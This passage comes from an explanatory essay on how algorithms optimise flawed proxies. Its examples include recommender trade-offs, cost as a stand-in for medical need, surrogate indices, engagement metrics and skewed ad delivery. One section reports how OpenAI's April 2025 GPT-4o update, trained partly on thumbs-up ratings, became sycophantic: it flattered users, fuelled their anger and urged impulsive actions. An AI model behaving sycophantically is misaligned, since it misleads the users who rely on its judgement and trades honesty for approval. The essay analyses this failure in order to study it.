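| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the site has spare capacity, so revenue and engagement can grow without any loss elsewhere. From the second row on, each gain requires a reduction in diversity and well-being. These trades initially raise the true value because the constraint uses squares, so lowering an attribute at 6 by a small amount frees more capacity than raising one at 3.74 by the same amount uses. The true value peaks at 20, the most that any combination can reach. After that, the stated objective keeps improving while the true value falls. Between the last two rows, the algorithm cuts diversity and well-being by a combined 2 points to raise revenue and engagement by a combined 0.14 points.

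Even a small weight on diversity and well-being would have prevented some of this, and a roughly correct weight would have prevented most of it. If the designers had given each a weight of 0.1, the algorithm would have stopped at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a true value of 15.5, because beyond that point giving up a unit of diversity would gain less than a tenth of a unit of revenue. With weights of 0.5, half the correct figure, the true value would have been 19.0. In this example, designers who are unsure of a weight would do much better to guess than to leave the goal out.

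The general results are about an algorithm that optimises without limit. Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy objective that rises with each stated attribute and omits at least one. If the process settles on a final state, every unstated attribute ends at its floor. Any amount above the floor uses resources, so the algorithm could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a stated one and get a higher score. It would therefore not yet have reached the best state for the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad result, if the floors are high enough for the organisation to accept.

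Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 2 that the loss has no limit if and only if, for every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. No limit here means that, for any incomplete proxy of the kind above, any unstated attribute and any level $u$, however low, full optimisation brings the true value down to $u$ or less if that attribute's floor is low enough.

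The loss the recommender can cause is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Allowing negative values wouldn't change that, because an attribute at −3 uses as much capacity as one at 3 once both are squared, so the algorithm gains nothing by going below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but their model requires a constraint that increases with each attribute, and a sum of squares does this only for positive values.

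A simpler case does produce the unlimited loss. Take two attributes, $a$ and $c$, with the constraint $a+c\le 0$ and the true value

$$U=(1-e^{-a})+(1-e^{-c})$$

and state only $a$. More of either attribute helps less and less, while a shortage hurts more and more. The best state is (0, 0), with a value of 0. If the floor for $c$ is −5, the algorithm ends at (5, −5), where the value is about −146. If the floor is −10, the value falls to about −22,000. Public safety or a company's solvency may behave more like $c$ than like content diversity.

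Neither theorem shows that a limited amount of optimisation does harm. They describe the end of the process, not how soon the turning point comes or whether a particular system will ever reach it. In the recommender example, outcomes improve throughout the first half of the process. A recommender that runs for years can take optimisation much further than an algorithm that ranks Boston's restaurants, because it can change what people publish and read, while the ranking algorithm can only choose among existing restaurants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell didn't test the model on a real system, so these comparisons are only a guide to where to look for problems.

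### Why it helps to update the objective

A designer who can revise the objective doesn't have to get it right for all time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

or the value of a little more of it relative to the resources this uses. In the recommender example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the other two about 0.08. Stating revenue and engagement is therefore the right choice at first.

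Theorem 3 shows that if the designer states the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, any improvement in the proxy near the current state also improves the true value. The guarantee ends when stated and unstated attributes become equally sensitive, which in this example is at (5, 5, 5, 5). A designer who checks regularly would stop there. One who checks late and finds the site at (7, 7, 1, 1) could switch the objective to diversity and well-being, which now have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for the others, and the true value would rise again.

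These guarantees need strong assumptions. The algorithm must not waste resources, so whatever it takes from an unstated attribute has to go into the stated ones. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial rise in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. And the designer has to see the attributes that the algorithm ignores. In the example, the designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and a review of the revenue figures alone would miss the turning point. Occasional surveys or interviews may be good enough for a quarterly review even if they are too slow or expensive for a daily ranking.

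Another option is to forbid changes to the unstated attributes. If the recommender had to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it would stop at the second row of the table with a value of 19.5, close to the best possible. This is harder to do in practice than in a model, because the designer would have to protect a long list of things, some of them unknown. It works better for one or two goals that the designer has already identified and can monitor.

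### Drafting an objective

Glaeser and colleagues think conversations with stakeholders can identify a complete set of objectives. If Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right, the set will never be complete. In the recommender example, though, adding goals helps even if some are still missing. Fully optimising one attribute gives a true value of 10, two give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20. The site starts at 16, so three stated goals would leave it better off even without the fourth.

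A sensible first step is to list the outcomes the decision affects, including effects on people outside the department that ordered the algorithm. Theorem 2 suggests ordering the list by how bad each outcome could get, because the worst losses come from unstated goals whose worst possible outcomes are very bad. A restaurant inspection programme, for example, can tolerate some wasted travel by inspectors much better than an outbreak of food poisoning.

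The next step is to imagine that the algorithm has achieved an excellent score but everyone regrets the result, and then to work out how that could have happened. If the managers in Kerr's insurance company had asked how complaints might fall to zero while accuracy got worse, they could have thought of overpayment in a few minutes. For restaurant inspections, the score could be high because inspectors had found many trivial faults, while a dangerous kitchen had yet to be inspected.

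How likely that is depends on the weights. Glaeser and colleagues use the trade-offs between minor, major and severe violations as their example of something a city must specify, but they give no reason for Boston's weights of 1, 2 and 5. In the six-week test period, inspectors found 1,593 minor, 153 major and 341 severe violations, for a weighted total of 3,604. Severe violations were 16% of the count but 47% of the weighted total. Giving them a weight of 10 would have raised that share to 64%, and equal weights would have lowered it to 16%.

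Changing the weights can also change which restaurant an inspector visits first. Suppose the algorithm predicts nine minor violations at a café, and one minor, one major and one severe violation at a grill. Under Boston's weights the café scores 9 and the grill 8, so the café comes first. If a severe violation counts as 10, the café still scores 9 but the grill scores 13. The order switches when the weight on a severe violation passes 6. Officials may find it hard to choose between weights of 5 and 10 in the abstract. They can more easily say how many minor violations they would leave undiscovered to find one severe one, and that number is the weight.

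Units matter when the formula combines different kinds of things. If the city subtracted inspectors' travel time from the score, a penalty of 1 point per minute would be sixty times as large as a penalty of 1 point per hour, and could keep inspectors near the office all year. Fairness between neighbourhoods is even harder to put into units.

Finally, someone who knows the work should read the extreme recommendations before anyone acts on them. Regressional and extremal errors are both most serious at the top of a ranking, which is where the inspectors will go. An experienced inspector could look at the first twenty kitchens and say which visits seem pointless and what those kitchens have in common. Rerunning the ranking with a few other plausible sets of weights also helps. If the same kitchens stay near the top, the department can stop arguing about whether a severe violation should count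 as 5 or 10. If many change places, an official who answers for the results should choose the weights and record why. Someone should also read the bottom of the list, because a kitchen that always ranks low would never get a visit, and the department may not want that for any kitchen.

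## Choosing the outcome to predict, including long-term results

An organisation can state its goal correctly and still get poor decisions from a predictive algorithm, because the algorithm learns to predict a recorded outcome that may measure the goal badly. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and they want to enrol the people who will be sickest. No database records how much care a person needs, but insurers record what each patient costs, so developers commonly train algorithms to predict cost instead. Cost seems a sensible target because sicker people tend to cost more.

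### Cost as a measure of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product of this kind. According to slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the product reaches 70 million American patients a year. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients with a risk score at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra-help programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, enrolment depended on their doctor's opinion.

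At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, and at any given score they also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill.

The algorithm was good at predicting its target, which was cost. Mullainathan notes in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* that it was well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care. The difference was about $1,800 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

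Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would both have a correct cost forecast of $8,000. Better cost data would make the forecasts more precise but wouldn't change the difference in illness between patients with the same forecast.

To measure how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those who qualified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation overstates what a new target could achieve, because it used the illnesses patients actually had, which an algorithm would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, changing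 only the target, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, points out that the study's findings concern a single algorithm at one medical centre. However, the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, and a target that combined cost with health removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare identify a key assumption behind the programme, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help. If some very ill patients gain little from it, even a perfect forecast of illness would be the wrong way to rank patients, just as a churn score was the wrong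 way to rank customers for retention offers.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapt the title of Kerr's article about employees. They argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it widely, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The hospital's case shows why. Developers normally test an algorithm by comparing its predictions with the recorded outcome, so an algorithm that has learned the errors in the record passes. The 2016 article's advice to use wide data wouldn't have helped, since extra details about each patient would only have improved the forecast of cost.

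### How to audit a target

Auditors can start by writing one sentence describing the outcome the organisation wants and another describing what the recorded number literally counts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, designed for health care, uses the term "label bias" for a mismatch between the two and asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. For the extra-help programme, the sentences would be "how ill this person will be" and "how much insurers will pay for this person". Auditors can then look for reasons why payments differ between equally ill people, such as distance from a clinic, time off work, insurance and trust in doctors.

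A model's strongest predictors can also show that its target is badly chosen. The checklist describes a model in which sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer predicted stroke. None is relevant to strokes, but all are common in people who use a lot of health care. The checklist treats this as a fault in the model's design. It may equally mean that the recorded outcome partly measured who goes to hospital, since a stroke is recorded only if somebody diagnoses it.

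The auditor next needs a second measure of the goal, one the algorithm did not learn from. Having it for a few hundred well-chosen cases may be enough to reveal a large gap. The auditor sorts cases into bands by score and compares the second measure between groups within each band. *Replication Study*, a university course exercise based on the hospital research, has students chart this comparison, with risk percentile on one axis and the average number of chronic conditions on the other. The lines for different groups should lie on top of each other. A gap matters most near the cut-off, where a small change in the score changes what happens to someone.

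The second measure may also be wrong. A chronic condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor will seem healthier than they are. This would probably have hidden part of the racial gap in the hospital study. Laboratory results have less of this problem, although they still require a visit. Several imperfect measures that agree are more convincing than any one of them, provided they do not share the same fault.

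Finally, the auditor retrains the algorithm on one or two alternative targets and lists the people who move across the cut-off. This takes little extra work once the data are in place, and it gives doctors or managers specific cases to read instead of an abstract argument about proxies. If hardly anyone moves, the choice of target isn't worth a long dispute.

The same procedure works for Boston's restaurants, where violations stand in for illness. A city could compare reports of food poisoning among restaurants with the same predicted score in different neighbourhoods. More illness in one of them might mean that inspectors there mark leniently, though it might also mean that its residents are quicker to report. (Cases with no recorded outcome at all cause a further problem, selective labels, which belongs to testing.)

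### Outcomes that arrive late

A record can also be inadequate because it stops too early. The company that chose Chinese products by forecast sales had this problem when customers later returned many of them.

Suppose a company earns $8 on each unit a customer keeps and loses $12 on each unit a customer returns. Product X will sell 1,000 units, and customers will return 30% of them. Product Y will sell 700, and customers will return 5%.

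| | Sold | Returned | Kept | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | $5,600 − $3,600 = $2,000 |
| Product Y | 700 | 35 | 665 | $5,320 − $420 = $4,900 |

An algorithm that ranks by sales chooses X, while one that ranks by value chooses Y and earns more than twice as much. With a return rate of $r$, each sale is worth $8-20r$ dollars on average, so at a rate above 40%, an algorithm that sells more loses the company more money. X would match Y only if its return rate fell to 15.5%.

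Returns arrive within months, so the importer could soon correct its forecasts, but some outcomes take much longer. *how to manage your algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the 2016 article, reports that product managers in the games industry often find ways to raise in-app purchases that weaken players' attachment to the game and later lose money. A studio might have to wait a year to measure the loss, and by then it would have changed the game again. It needs a way to estimate the later result from what players do in the first few weeks.

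### Estimating the long run from early signs

Economists have formalised one way to do this. The surrogate index, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define it, is the long-term outcome that one would predict for a person from several short-term ones:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ the short-term outcomes (the surrogates), and $X$ what was known about the person beforehand. An analyst estimates $\mu$ from historical records in which $Y$ is already known. The analyst then runs a short experiment, calculates $\mu$ for everyone in it, and subtracts the average for people who did not receive the change from the average for people who did. With random assignment, that difference is the estimated long-term effect.

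Take an invented online shop that cares about profit per customer over a year. In its past records, predicted annual profit is $10, plus $6 for each order in the first month, minus $15 for each return in the first month. The shop tests a new page layout. Customers with the old layout average 1.2 orders and 0.2 returns, and those with the new one 1.5 orders and 0.4 returns. The estimated long-term effect is

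$$6\times(1.5-1.2)-15\times(0.4-0.2)=-1.2$$

or a loss of $1.20 per customer, even though orders rose by a quarter. The weights of 6 and −15 come from the historical data, so nobody has to guess how many orders make up for a return.

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same $X$, who gets the change is unrelated to how they would have turned out. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy requires that the change affects the long-term outcome only in ways that the surrogates capture:

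$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

where $W$ records whether the person received the change, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Two customers with the same orders, returns and background should have the same expected annual profit whichever layout they saw. If the new layout also irritates people who put up with it for six months and then leave, the assumption fails. Comparability requires that customers with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same range of long-term outcomes in the historical records as in the experiment. It would fail if the shop had recently made returns free, because a return would then be a weaker sign of an unhappy customer.

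A company with only these two sets of data cannot test surrogacy or comparability. Its historical records do not show who would have received the change, and its experiment has not run long enough to show the final outcome. Athey and colleagues do show how large the error from a failure of surrogacy could be. If the change has an effect of at most $c$ on the long-term outcome that bypasses the surrogates, the estimate is wrong by at most

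$$c\cdot E\!\left[\frac{\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))}{\rho(X)\,(1-\rho(X))}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a person received the change, given what is in the brackets. If the surrogates barely reveal who received it, the fraction is close to 1 and the error can be almost as large as $c$. The shop that estimated a loss of $1.20 could therefore not be sure even of the sign unless it could rule out a hidden benefit of that size.

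Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with click-bait. Suppose past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked were often interested and went on to buy. An index based only on clicks will give a high value to a new advertisement that tricks people into clicking. Adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, because tricked visitors leave quickly. Using several surrogates also protects against "teaching to the test" in schools, where one exam score can rise without any lasting gain in skill.

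Even with more surrogates, an index may be biased by hidden causes that affect both short-term and long-term outcomes. For example, some people use a service heavily this week and are still using it next year because they have a lot of free time. Much of the correlation between short-term and long-term use in the historical data then comes from free time, rather than from short-term use causing long-term use. A feature that gets people to visit more often does not give them more free time, so the index will overestimate its long-term benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop estimators for data with hidden causes of this kind.

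### Tests against known long-term results

Researchers can test the index on old experiments whose final results they already know. Athey and colleagues used GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside and estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They then worked out what an analyst would have concluded at various dates. The figures are percentage points of employment.

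| Quarters observed | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so an analyst who assumed that early gains would last would have been badly wrong for years. The index was close to the truth after six quarters. After one quarter, however, it was less accurate than the simple extrapolation, and it was off by more than 5 points despite a standard error of only 0.3. Someone using the method for the first time would not have known whether the index was accurate yet.

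The Riverside data also allowed a direct test of the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, surrogacy looked acceptable, but there was a small, statistically clear violation of comparability. People in Riverside ended up with employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate was still good despite this. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Such a record seems a sounder basis for trust than the theory alone.

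Netflix tried a simpler version on a much larger set of experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared decisions after 14 days with decisions after 63 days in 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, which had 1,098 test arms in total. Their index used only the outcome's daily values from the first two weeks, each with its own weight. They report that the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time.

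That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of arms had no significant effect after 63 days, so calling every arm insignificant would have been right 79% of the time. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so agreement could not have exceeded 92.5%. Precision and recall are more informative. Of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significantly positive effect at 63 days and none had a significantly negative one. They included 65% of the arms that the 63-day results would have justified launching.

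Zhang and colleagues think shorter tests are worth the missed improvements. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for them, and cutting the length of a test from two months to two weeks could increase capacity by up to 300%. Their argument assumes that extra experiments cost little and that the company has enough good ideas to test. Nine weeks is also a short period for measuring long-term results in a subscription business, and the first two weeks are part of the 63-day average that the index predicts.

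*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period in its study of discounts for a newspaper's subscribers. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice.

### When short-term and long-term effects point in opposite directions

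People who run experiments for a living find that short-term measures mislead less often than the 2016 article might lead a manager to expect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for an effect to be positive in the short run and negative in the long run, or the reverse. But the size of an effect often changes, and for advertising it can keep changing for months. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of more advertising after one year could be more than double those after two months.

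Reversals do happen, and they tend to follow changes to content quality, prices, or how hard a game pushes its players to spend. Several known cases involve the click-bait problem that Luca and colleagues described. In one, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms against click-bait and pages full of ads made the most difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

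A change can affect engagement one way in the short term and the opposite way in the long term. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher after a year. When Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results, they put more effort into refining their queries, which a careless analyst could have counted as engagement. They then gradually came back less often.

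A company that judged these changes after two weeks would have got several of them wrong, and according to Sigerson and colleagues, most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The evidence that reversals are rare is also limited, because platforms stop experiments that go very badly and keep only a few running for long, so nobody has a representative sample. The participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Reversals are also more likely to be published than confirmations because they are more interesting, which biases the published record toward reversals.

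The participants were not very impressed by elaborate indices. They thought a short-run measure of the outcome of interest was often hard to beat, and decision-makers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it moved. The participants preferred indices learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records, although few companies have enough long experiments to learn from. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

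One participant described how a team could ruin a good surrogate. If past experiments show that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team judged on day-7 activity could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise but would no longer predict activity on day 60, much as happened with the money-supply statistics when central banks began to target them.

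For routine changes, a company can therefore use a simple short-run measure and accept some errors. For changes to content quality, pricing or monetisation, it should keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for many months. Even a few of these long experiments let it check whether the short-run measure has been accurate, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing else can replace them.

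### Engagement and what people want

Waiting longer doesn't help if the measure is wrong. A platform that records clicks and viewing time over five years still measures only what people did, so it has the same fault as the "smart" pantry that keeps restocking crisps.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, presents a formal model of this idea. Users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment differs from what they would choose on reflection. The platform wants to make them better off but can see only their engagement. In the model, users can have long sessions from which they get very little, and a platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

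A simplified version with invented numbers shows how that happens. Someone opens a video app for one clip, which is worth 4 units to her. After each clip, she watches another on impulse with probability $p$, and each extra clip costs her 0.5 units of time she would rather have spent elsewhere. She watches $p/(1-p)$ extra clips on average, so a session is worth

$$4-0.5\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, she watches two clips in total and the session is worth 3.5. If the platform finds more compelling clips and $p$ rises to 0.8, she watches five and the session is worth 2, so engagement more than doubles while she loses nearly half the benefit. At $p=0.9$, she would watch ten clips for a net value of −0.5, and on reflection she deletes the app. Until then, the platform would have appeared to be improving when measured by viewing time.

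In this model, the same rise in viewing would make her better off if each extra clip added 0.5 units of value for her instead of subtracting 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether more engagement helps or harms users depends on which qualities of the content the platform changes. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from viewing time alone, so it needs other evidence of what people value, such as whether they would choose to install the app again. The model explains how people can use a platform heavily and still regret it, but it doesn't estimate how many real users do.

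Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Following a plan registered in advance, they compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

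Milli and colleagues then explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, which is a drawback if a platform wants its users to meet other views. Survey answers are also an imperfect proxy. The audit covered one platform at one point in time, and it compared the content of people's feeds but did not track whether a different feed would have kept them on the platform longer. Milli and colleagues recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

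### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

A chatbot can be trained towards the wrong outcome in the same way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

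The company trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Together, the signals and their weights form an objective like a recommender's. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that tell them they are right.

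Suppose the original signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have no weight, training favours the honest reply. If they have weight $w$, the totals are $0.8+0.5w$ and $0.5+0.9w$, so the flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.75, even though the original signal is still in place. OpenAI similarly believes that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

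The reward also favoured immediate reactions over later ones. Someone may enjoy praise for a bad business plan at first but feel differently after spending their savings on it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's initial statement, in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

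Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Those user tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. They therefore had the same fault they needed to detect, just as checking cost forecasts against actual costs would have missed the problem in the hospital. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

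OpenAI's early account of its own mistake does not isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. An experiment that trained the same model with and without the thumbs signal would be better evidence. Still, the company had little reason to invent an explanation that reflected poorly on its testing.

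Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to give more weight to the judgement of people who try out a model by hand, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user tests look good. For that to work, somebody has to be willing to hold back a product that users appear to like because a few testers object, even if those testers can't yet measure the problem.

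## Giving weight to goals that are hard to measure

A soft goal often comes to light only because someone is uneasy enough to speak up. The West Coast city's health department had for decades chosen restaurants to inspect mostly at random, with extra visits to past offenders. In the 2016 article, reprinted in Harvard Business Review's *On AI, Analytics, and the New Machine Age*, the official who worried about what an algorithm would do to poor neighbourhoods began with "I don't know how to bring this up." She could not have found the problem in the violation records, because they contain nothing about how many inspections are too many for one neighbourhood. Luca and colleagues find that the concerns people voice at such meetings are most often about fairness or the handling of sensitive situations.

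She spoke before the city adopted the algorithm, so the designers could still account for her concern. Two well-known studies of online advertising describe goals that people noticed only after an algorithm had been undermining those goals.

### Goals noticed too late

The first is the study of arrest-record advertisements that Luca and colleagues cite, Sweeney's (2013) *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*. A search for Latanya Sweeney's own name had brought up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although the company behind it had no arrest record under that name. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names had been given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies. She searched for each name on google.com and on reuters.com, where Google also supplied the advertisements. Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, placed the most advertisements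 and, unlike its main competitors, used the word "arrest" in some. On reuters.com, the word appeared in 60% of the company's advertisements for Black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. On google.com, 92% of its advertisements for Black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names suggested an arrest.

Luca and colleagues state as fact that searchers' clicks caused the difference, but Sweeney treats this as one possibility. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same search, and Google would at first show them equally often, then favour whichever got more clicks. This can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in what people see. If 1.1% of searchers click on the arrest text and 1% on a neutral one, an algorithm with enough data will show the arrest text nearly every time. But Instant Checkmate might also have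 supplied different texts for different names, or Google's method of storing advertisements for fast delivery might have favoured some of them. The company's founders told Sweeney that they gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If that is true, clicks are a more likely cause, but she could not check.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a skew with a different origin, the price of advertising. They studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that the advertiser explicitly wanted shown equally to men and women. Men saw it 20% more often, according to the magazine article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). Advertisers pay more to reach younger women because they are a prized audience, so an algorithm that buys the most views per dollar buys more views by men. Scientific American's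 *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* attributes the higher price to women making more of the household's purchasing decisions.

The price difference appeared on other platforms too. On Twitter, about 52,000 views by men cost $31, or roughly 60 cents per thousand, and about 66,000 views by women cost $46, or roughly 70 cents per thousand. Women saw that advertisement more often than men did, so a higher price does not always mean fewer views. But it still pushes an algorithm that only minimizes cost toward showing advertisements to men.

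Asking coworkers for their concerns, as Luca and colleagues recommend, might not have caught either problem. The people consulted might not have included anyone called Latanya, and the skew in the job advertisement depended on what other companies were bidding. Counting views by sex after the first week would have revealed the skew. Designers therefore need to check who gets what once the algorithm is running, and to ask the people affected as well as the people who ordered the software.

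### What a ceiling costs

Luca and colleagues do not report how high the West Coast city's limit on inspections was or what the city gave up by setting it, but a hypothetical example shows how a city could find out.

Suppose a city can make 100 inspections. District A, a poor neighbourhood, has 60 restaurants, and the algorithm predicts 6 violations at each. District B has 140 restaurants, and the algorithm predicts 6 violations at each of 40 and 3 at each of the other 100. Without restrictions, the city inspects all 60 restaurants in A and the 40 in B with the higher prediction, and expects to find 600 violations.

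A ceiling of 50 in A moves ten inspections to B, where only the cleaner restaurants are left. The expected total falls by 30 violations to 570, a loss of 3 for each inspection moved. This loss per inspection is the ceiling's shadow price, the amount of the main objective the city gives up for one more unit of the other goal. Since the loss is the same for every inspection moved, the city can easily work out the effect of other ceilings.

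| Ceiling in A | Expected violations found | Share of A inspected | Share of B inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 100% | 29% |
| 50 | 570 | 83% | 36% |
| 40 | 540 | 67% | 43% |
| 30 | 510 | 50% | 50% |

A ceiling sacrifices some of the hard goal to protect the soft one, unless equally promising restaurants are available elsewhere or the ceiling is so high that the algorithm never reaches it, in which case it protects nobody. Luca and colleagues make it sound as if there were no such tradeoff when they write that a ceiling achieves the hard goal while respecting the soft one.

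To choose a ceiling from the table, officials also have to define "excessive". If they want restaurants in both districts to have the same chance of a visit, the ceiling has to be 30, and inspectors would be expected to find 90 fewer violations. If they want equally dirty kitchens to be treated equally, the unrestricted list already does this, because it includes every kitchen with 6 expected violations in either district. A ceiling of 50 meets neither definition. It may still be a sensible compromise, but someone should be able to explain which aims it is meant to balance.

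Fewer inspections would help some people in a poor neighbourhood but may harm others. Restaurant owners in A, the group the official was concerned about, would face fewer fines and disruptions, while diners there would eat food from kitchens that the city had decided not to check. In a city where inspectors mainly give advice, inspections would be a benefit, and residents might complain about the ceiling on them. The job advertisement was a similar case, since women lost out by not seeing it.

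### Why a penalty can overshoot

Instead of a ceiling, the designers could have included the burden on A in the objective with its own weight. They would subtract a penalty $p$ for every inspection in A. If the city makes $n$ inspections there and uses the rest as well as it can in B, it expects to find $420+3n$ violations, so the algorithm maximises

$$420+3n-pn=420+(3-p)n$$

With a penalty of 2.9, each inspection in A still adds 0.1 to the score, so the algorithm schedules all 60, as it would with no penalty. With a penalty of 3.1, each one subtracts 0.1, so the algorithm schedules none. It sends inspectors to 60 of the cleaner restaurants in B instead, and the expected total drops to 420. At exactly 3, any number of inspections in A from 0 to 60 gives the same score, so no fixed penalty will reliably produce 50.

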